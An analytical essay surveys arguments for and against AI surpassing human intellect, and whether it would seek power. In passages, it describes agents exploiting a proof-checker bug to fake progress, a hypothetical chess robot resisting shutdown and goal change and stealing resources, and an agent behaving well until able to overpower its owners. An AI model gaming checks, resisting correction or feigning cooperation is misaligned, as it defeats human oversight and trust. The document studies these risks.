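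Bishop infers from the three arguments that there will always be a "humanity gap", meaning broad aspects of human mentality that AI cannot match, and that a person working with an AI will therefore always be more powerful than the AI alone. This prediction doesn't follow, because even if a person contributes understanding that the machine lacks, the person also contributes errors and delay. Human helpers once improved on what chess programs could do alone, but a player who overrules a modern program will usually make its play worse.

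Bishop does not think the gap between machine and human intellect makes people safe. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, his short version for general readers, concludes that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming more intelligent than people. He mainly fears autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. As a harmless example of escalation, he describes two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in April 2011 until an out-of-print book about flies cost $23,698,655.93.

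### Dreyfus and skills without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a kind of AI that is no longer dominant. Its programs manipulated word-like symbols according to rules written by programmers. Dreyfus argued that human expertise does not work this way. An experienced driver or nurse responds at once to a whole situation and often cannot state any rule for doing so. In his view, such skills depend on having a body and on a background familiarity with the world that nobody could write out in full, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it. He did not regard AI's early successes as evidence of progress towards human intellect and, in Bishop's version of his comparison, likened them to a monkey getting a little nearer to the moon by climbing a tree.

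Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950 by saying that our failure to find complete rules for human behaviour does not show that there are none. Dreyfus was nevertheless largely right about experts, and psychologists now commonly distinguish fast, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. But he wrongly assumed that a computer could have a skill only if somebody could write down the rules for it. Training can give a neural network a skill that neither its makers nor human experts can put into words. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for arithmetic on connection strengths, not rules about patients or traffic.

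Dreyfus saw that systems that learn called for a different argument. In the 1992 edition of the book, he argued that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had something like their bodies. There is still a good case for this as a claim about copying human learning. *The New Associationism* (2026), which takes AI seriously as a model of human learning, concedes that today's systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that humans do not. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) says that current AI still cannot learn as humans do. It proposes a system that learns by both observing and acting, and switches between the two according to signals it generates itself.

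None of this prevents a machine from exceeding human results. Learning from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes is inefficient, but developers need to do it only once for each model. Lacking a body remains a serious obstacle for physical work and for work that depends on know-how nobody has recorded. It is a much smaller obstacle in programming, mathematics or written persuasion, where nearly all of the work is done in symbols.

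Dreyfus's scepticism has proved a poor guide to what programs would do. A chess program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. Programs later surpassed the best Go players, who often explain their moves by intuition. Language models now hold ordinary conversations, which he thought required the background familiarity that comes from living a human life.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more general argument, which they repeat in the 2025 second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say that people would need a mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence to engineer its equal, because a computer can only carry out mathematical models. That system, the brain and body, is complex in a technical sense taken from physics. It contains many kinds of elements that affect one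 another in different ways, and it constantly takes in and uses up energy. Its elements and boundaries change, and its past does not fix a stable set of probabilities for its future. Mathematics can describe the planets, where a few bodies obey one force, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that no model can reproduce the behaviour of a complex system closely enough to build another one.

In their view, machine learning does not solve this problem. A trained network is itself a mathematical model that works only as long as new cases resemble its training data, and people and societies keep producing cases that don't.

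The first step of the argument is flawed because engineers need a model of the brain only if they intend to build a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without modelling anything, and developers train language models without a theory of how people produce language. An inexact model can also be useful. The atmosphere has most of the properties on Landgrebe and Smith's list, and nobody can reproduce its behaviour exactly, but forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well.

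Landgrebe and Smith can answer that any machine that acts among people, however it was built, must deal with conversations, markets and wars, which are complex systems. That is true, but people have no exact models of these systems either. Human generals and investors rely on approximations that are often bad. A machine would only have to use better ones, and nothing in the argument shows that it can't. So if Landgrebe and Smith's mathematics is right, it counts against copying a human mind faithfully, including by emulating a brain in software, but leaves open whether a different kind of system could get better results.

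They also concluded that machines would not master human language, because a conversation can develop in any direction. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. One can still defend the prediction by requiring that a machine never lose track of the conversation or misjudge the speaker, but many people don't meet that standard either.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

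Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, who appeal to mathematics in general terms, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, but argue that no one could use machine learning to build its equal in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

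$$p(A) \ge g + \epsilon(n)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- p(A) is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation, meaning something that people might do in it.
- 𝒟, which determines p(A), is the probability distribution that the situations, and what people do in them, come from.
- g is the success rate of blind guessing, which equals the share of all possible behaviours that are human-like.
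- n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, a measure of how complex the situation is.
- ε(n) is the margin over guessing. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

The standard Dr. Ingenia's algorithm must meet is deliberately low. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time. With n at 100 and a required margin over guessing of 1/n², the algorithm would need to succeed 5.01 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia also needs only a modest chance of finding such an algorithm.

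The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. In that problem, somebody supplies examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer, and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which. This can be hard because answers from a good cipher look random to anyone without the key, even though a short program with the key predicts them perfectly. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

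Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the examples, test the resulting algorithm on new ones, and repeat this a reasonable number of times. If the best algorithm clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, it almost certainly doesn't. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for computers that make random choices, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such learning method exists.

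Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the time and data needed to build a human-like AI would grow astronomically as situations became more complex, so any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that seems human only under careless testing. They extend the result to single capacities such as language and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because no one could put the pieces together in a reasonable time.

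Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses the symbol 𝒟 in two different senses. The paper he criticises introduces 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof 𝒟 is any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "AGI" with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, without changing the mathematics, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from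 bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method that suits the structure of its data can succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail, as networks whose design suits natural images have done. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

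The argument that learning from human data is infeasible might be repaired by noting that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, so learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. He does not claim to have proved that learning from human data is feasible.

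Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises another objection to the view that physical processes cannot feasibly produce human-level language. The Earth is a physical system that produced people, so either the task was feasible or something exponentially unlikely happened. This objection weakens the broad claim that making minds is intractable more than it weakens the theorem itself, because evolution did not work by sampling human behaviour.

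*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, has also published Guerzhoy's criticism of it. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their view. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, an announcement of their 2026 paper, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, or even get close.

Language models fit that position poorly. Their basic training is to predict what people wrote next, a kind of human behaviour, and they do it far better than chance. Strictly, this cannot contradict the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex and allows success on small cases. But van Rooij and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", and since then the systems have moved on to much longer and harder tasks, including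 research mathematics.

They could reply that they were writing about likeness to people, not results. The formula supports that reading, because a behaviour counts as a success only if people might display it in the same situation. A chess move or a proof that no human would have found counts as an error. Even a repaired theorem would therefore limit how closely a machine can imitate people, and a machine that surpassed people would fail Dr. Ingenia's test.

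## Arguments that machines will go beyond human intellect

Even if no argument rules out machines surpassing people, that doesn't show that they will. People who expect this say that human intelligence is not a natural limit, and that machines will speed up their own progress by helping to build better machines. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

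### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a set of premises that critics could attack one at a time. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows, on the condition that no "defeater" intervenes:

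1. Before long, someone will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban, that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

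Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine whose parts obey natural laws. People keep getting better at simulating biological machines, so they should eventually be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could do this. Penrose's objection matters less here because the machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If brains use unusual quantum processes, engineers might build devices that use them too.

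The other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or great luck. Both arguments make a good case that human-level intelligence is physically possible to build, but neither gives much evidence about when anyone will build it. Developers have made the most progress by training neural networks, and Chalmers had listed machine learning as another possible route. Doubts about brain emulation are therefore a weaker objection than they were in 2010.

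### Past the human level

Chalmers's argument from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate emulation would only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

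Chalmers finds it unlikely that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only just reached the highest possible intelligence. A better objection today is that language models might level off near the ability of the people whose writing they learn from. Training by reward does not have that limit. For example, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself.

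A popular, stronger argument is that AI will pass through the human range almost instantly, because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are nearly identical in design and so the gap between them must be tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses an analogy with rocket cars to show why this doesn't follow. Some cars in a yard may barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken, and an afternoon of repairs would make them fast. But someone building a car from scratch can't expect to get from a crawl to rocket speed in an afternoon. Differences between people may likewise come largely from harmful mutations in one shared design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago and did not quickly reach those of the living. AI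 could therefore spend years within the human range before surpassing it.

### Good's feedback loop

Good's idea that each machine could design a better one supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers points out that this requires a "proportionality thesis", according to which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the last, then after 49 generations the machines will be more than a hundred times as capable as at the start. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21 percent more capable than at the start, however many generations follow.

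Chalmers has little evidence for proportionality. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two sound objections. First, this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

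Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises with the first. This version avoids ranking minds on a single scale, but its defenders have to show for each ability that it rises with programming. Chalmers finds this link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

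He thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the government might block such machines, they agreed it would not, because a foreign power might then build them first.

### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

A more recent account comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, who include Legg and Hutter, set a very high threshold for superintelligence. On almost any task, it would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems, because digital systems have several advantages over brains:

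- **Copying.** Engineers can copy a system's memories as well as its program, and can pause or restart any of the copies.
- **Shared experience.** Systems of the same design can exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their connections, so each can benefit directly from what the others have learned.
- **Memory.** Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
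- **Bandwidth.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.

Korteling and colleagues had already described some of these differences. Genewein and colleagues add that the differences widen as computing power grows, whereas people benefit much less from better computers. High bandwidth may also be a disadvantage. They cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact concepts because they can take in and express so little information, and that machines without this limit might never learn to form them. However, training on human text seems to give models at least some of these concepts.

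AI could surpass human organisations through copying, even if no single system became cleverer than a person. Suppose that developers can afford to run only 1,000 human-level systems at first, and that the available computing power, adjusted for efficiency, grows tenfold a year. After five years they could run 100 million, or 1 million at a hundred times the speed. How much these systems could achieve together depends on the task. Human groups do well partly because their members have different skills, and nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models would gain from its size.

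Such groups are one of four pathways to superintelligence in the DeepMind account, and developers can follow all four at once. Another is to keep increasing computing power, model size and data. Researchers might also discover better methods than today's neural networks. The last is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors. They can write better code, design better chips, and produce data and tools for later systems to learn from.

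Genewein and colleagues also list what could slow progress, and what might counteract each of these frictions:

| Friction | Why it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supply of good human text grows more slowly than the models | Simulations, practice and text that models generate |
| Money and resources | Spending, chip production and energy supply cannot multiply for ever | Income from AI and more efficient technology |
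| Limits of neural networks | Current methods may not be enough for AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Human concepts | Systems that learn from human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a general test that works above the human level | Tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
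| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition may lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and between states |

The evaluation problem is especially serious for self-improvement, because the process will improve whatever the test measures. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents protested and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improving system that relied on a checker like this could get better at cheating without getting better at mathematics.

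### Limits that apply to any intelligence

A superintelligence would still have limits. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information always takes some energy. Some experiments on living bodies or whole economies cannot be simulated accurately, so they take as long as the real processes do. There are also mathematical questions that no program can answer, and others that would take any computer far too long.

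These limits have little bearing on what a machine could do in practice. No machine will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an impossibly large number of positions, but programs that are far from perfect beat every human player.

Critics of rapid progress have a better case when they appeal to the limits of prediction. Small errors in weather or political forecasts grow quickly, and beyond a certain point extra computing power does little to help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts this but notes that people may be far from the limit. Its main evidence is a forecasting tournament on world events. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They also predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants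 predicted events 100 days ahead. The tournament shows that forecasters can do much better than most experts, but it doesn't show how much they could improve on the superforecasters.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the pace of progress through effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth factors:

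$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25 \approx 10$$

- Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades.
- Spending on computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade.
- Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year, so developers need only a third as much computing power to match the previous year's performance.

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which agrees with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years.

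Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last, because five more years at the same rate would require almost a hundred times today's yearly spending. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 410-fold over four years instead of 10,000-fold. The total is also uncertain because the factors are multiplied together, which multiplies their errors. For example, the figure for algorithms could be too low. It comes from image recognition, and a more recent estimate for modern AI models is sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold a year.

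Effective compute also measures the resources developers put in, which may be a poor guide to the abilities that result. An algorithm that reproduces last year's result with a third of the compute does not necessarily make anything new possible. Genewein and colleagues accept that steady gains in ability might require exponential growth in effective compute. Their estimate is therefore better evidence that existing abilities will become cheap and plentiful than that new ones will appear.

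### A model of the feedback loop

If AI speeds up AI research, growth may not continue at a constant rate. A simple model of this is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{p}$$

Here A is the capability of AI systems and t is time, in suitable units. The left-hand side is how fast capability grows, and p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress.

Each doubling has to add twice as much capability as the one before, but progress is also 2 to the power p times as fast, so each doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − p) times as long as the last. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and at p = 0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long. The table shows the time needed to reach various levels of capability, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

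| Capability, relative to the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 times | 4.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 times | 74.8 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Infinite | never | never | 3.4 |

If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 75 years at p = 0.5 but only three years and four months at p = 1.5. The two cases reach their second doubling only about eight months apart, so it will be hard to tell from early data which one is right.

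Nothing real becomes infinite, so for p above 1 the model must fail at some point. Thorstad cites a similar curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population growth in 1960. The curve implied an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion follows the same kind of curve, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Thorstad accepts that the early improvements Bostrom describes, such as training on more data, are plausible, but sees no reason to expect them to continue through many rounds.

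### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The evidence about p comes mostly from the history of research. Economists often summarise it with a number r, the number of times a technology's capability doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its capability doubles the research effort. Then p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 gives a p of 1.5, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

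Thorstad's main evidence against acceleration is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad says AI researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

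Research productivity is falling, but that doesn't by itself put r below 1, where r is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chips improved through about 21 doublings while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied more researchers, and nothing else had held progress back, it would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, developers could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months.

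Chips are not the best comparison, because better ones require new factories. AI software can improve on existing hardware, so recent work concentrates on software. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad partly with estimates of r for software. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader corrected the 90 percent confidence interval for one estimate to 0.82 to 2.42. The formula above then gives a p between about 0.78 and 1.59, so the estimate is compatible with both slowing and explosive growth.

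The formula also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In the same discussion, Kirk-Giannini defended this by imagining copies of a researcher named Ava. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people eventually has to take less able ones. A critic replied that a few copies might add their full share, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots and be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini is probably right about the first few copies, but the critic has a point when there are very many. If extra copies add less and less, p is lower than the formula suggests.

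Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting. Weather forecasting supports him better than chess and Go, which are weak evidence because players' ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

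### Bottlenecks and the weaker claim

A feedback loop can also slow down because one part of the work cannot be sped up. A research project might take 100 days, with 90 for thinking and programming and 10 for an experiment that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could go at most ten times as fast. Thorstad concludes that an explosion requires people or machines to overcome every major bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI researchers would have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments.

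Automation can also spread from one field to another, which makes an explosion more likely. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors whose discoveries help one another. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips might speed up software research. In their model, automation offsets the falling returns to research and strengthens the links between sectors. They derive a condition under which growth becomes faster than exponential, but researchers still have to estimate the values that determine whether the real economy meets it.

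In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once each turn of the loop could get no shorter, which makes growth towards infinity somewhat less likely. But progress could still be very fast. If p is 1.5, the first doubling takes a year, and no doubling can take less than a month, acceleration would stop after about eight doublings, and capability would then keep doubling every month.

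Kirk-Giannini and Davidson therefore separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and say the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar view. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

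This is compatible with much of Thorstad's case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. The worry that machines will surpass people requires much less. If p were below 1 and AI took thirty years to become ten times as productive as the best human scientists, there would be no explosion, but machines would still have surpassed human intellect.

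## Would greater intelligence be dangerous?

Machines could surpass people in every field without harming them, so expecting danger requires a further argument that connects ability with harm. The usual argument is that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to acquire power.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that excelled at these could still devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible.

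Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except any that falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner, and therefore effective at getting what he wants.

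The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for feeling safe, but it is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because knowing that a mind devoted to paperclips is possible doesn't help much in predicting which minds developers will build. Bostrom did add that a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than human values. But developers of language models don't write in a goal, and nobody knows how simple or inhuman the goals that result from training are.

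### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would also resist being made to care about checkers, because that change would make it play less chess. It has reasons to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and since nothing in its goal counts against hurting anyone, it has reason to break into computers or rob banks if necessary to get them.

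Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal may not limit these intermediate goals. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if the checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

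Such reasons depend on ability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody unplugs it. If it cooperates with its owners, there is a 30 percent chance that they will unplug it anyway, so it can expect 700 wins. If it resists, they will overpower and unplug it half the time, which leaves 500, so cooperation is the better policy. But if the robot becomes capable enough to cut the owners' chance of success to 10 percent, resistance brings 900 expected wins. Its goal has not changed, and until then it behaved perfectly. Bostrom warns that the conduct of such an agent could "instantly take a sinister turn" when its situation changed, so good behaviour by weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones.

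The reasoning applies best to an agent that cares about the future and pursues one goal without restraint. An agent may gain nothing by seizing resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces equally powerful rivals. Omohundro himself says these tendencies will be present unless something counteracts them, and he recommends giving machines cooperative goals and constraining them with laws.

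### What a fixed objective leaves out

Stuart Russell explains how a well-meant objective could produce a dangerous agent. Developers traditionally give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it, but no objective mentions everything that people value. Russell calls this the "King Midas Problem", after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the phrase from Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

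Suppose a machine controls 100 units of river water and its objective is to grow as much grain as possible. A mediocre planner finds a way to bring 60 units to the fields, and the river survives on the other 40. A better planner brings all 100, because the objective gives no value to the river. The objective omitted the river from the beginning, but this did serious damage only when the planning improved. Adding the river to the objective would help until the machine's plans affected something else that nobody had thought to include.

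A machine that clever would surely know that people want their river, but training by reward can leave a gap between what a machine knows people want and what it aims at. For example, the agents in Genewein and colleagues' simulated mathematics conference cheated the proof checker instead of proving theorems. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

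### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turns these ideas into an argument about the real world. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It says that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over humans.
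2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
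6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six gives the overall probability. Carlsmith put it at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later, and called his estimate highly unstable. The numbers below are illustrative, not Carlsmith's, and show the overall probability if every premise is given the same probability.

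| Probability of each premise | First four all true | All six true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% |
| 80% | 41% | 26% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% |

Raising the probability of each premise from 60 to 70 percent more than doubles the overall probability, a change about as large as Carlsmith's own revision. I doubt that anyone can tell 60 percent from 70 percent on questions like these, so the overall figure is a rough guide at best.

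 The middle column matters too, because a trillion dollars' worth of damage would be a disaster even if people then regained control.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss the objection that an argument with many premises fails if any one of them is false. They reply that AI already does harm and that even a benign system is dangerous in the wrong hands. That is true, but it doesn't make any of Carlsmith's premises more likely. It does show that his argument describes only one way disaster could happen, as he says, so a false premise would rule out that scenario but leave others possible.

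Carlsmith is also careful about inferring power from intelligence. He calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. And chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build. He worries that a capable agent with the wrong objective could work against the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

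### Must someone build in a drive to dominate?

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun think this worry projects human nature onto machines. People compete for status and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Engineers can build intelligence without this competitiveness, though the two seem to belong together because they evolved in the same animals. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters but have no ambitions. LeCun therefore thinks machines will want to dominate only if people build that desire into them.

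This objection relies on something very close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and goals are separate, intelligence brings neither a lust for power nor kindness. Bostrom agrees that nobody should expect humanlike passions in a machine, but he argues that an agent can seek survival or power without any drive for it. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

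The lack of inherited drives makes machines safer in one way, because a machine need not feel envy or want revenge. But evolution also gave people sympathy, loyalty and concern for their reputation, and a machine need not have those either. Its behaviour would also be harder to predict, because people usually predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. Language models may be an intermediate case. They learn from human writing, which is full of characters who scheme and cling to life, so they could pick up some of this behaviour without having evolved it.

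Pinker and LeCun's reassurance is strongest for systems that have no lasting goals, because a program that answers one question and stops has little to protect. It is weaker for agents that carry out long plans, which are more useful and which companies already sell.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but say the two don't then combine into a valid argument.

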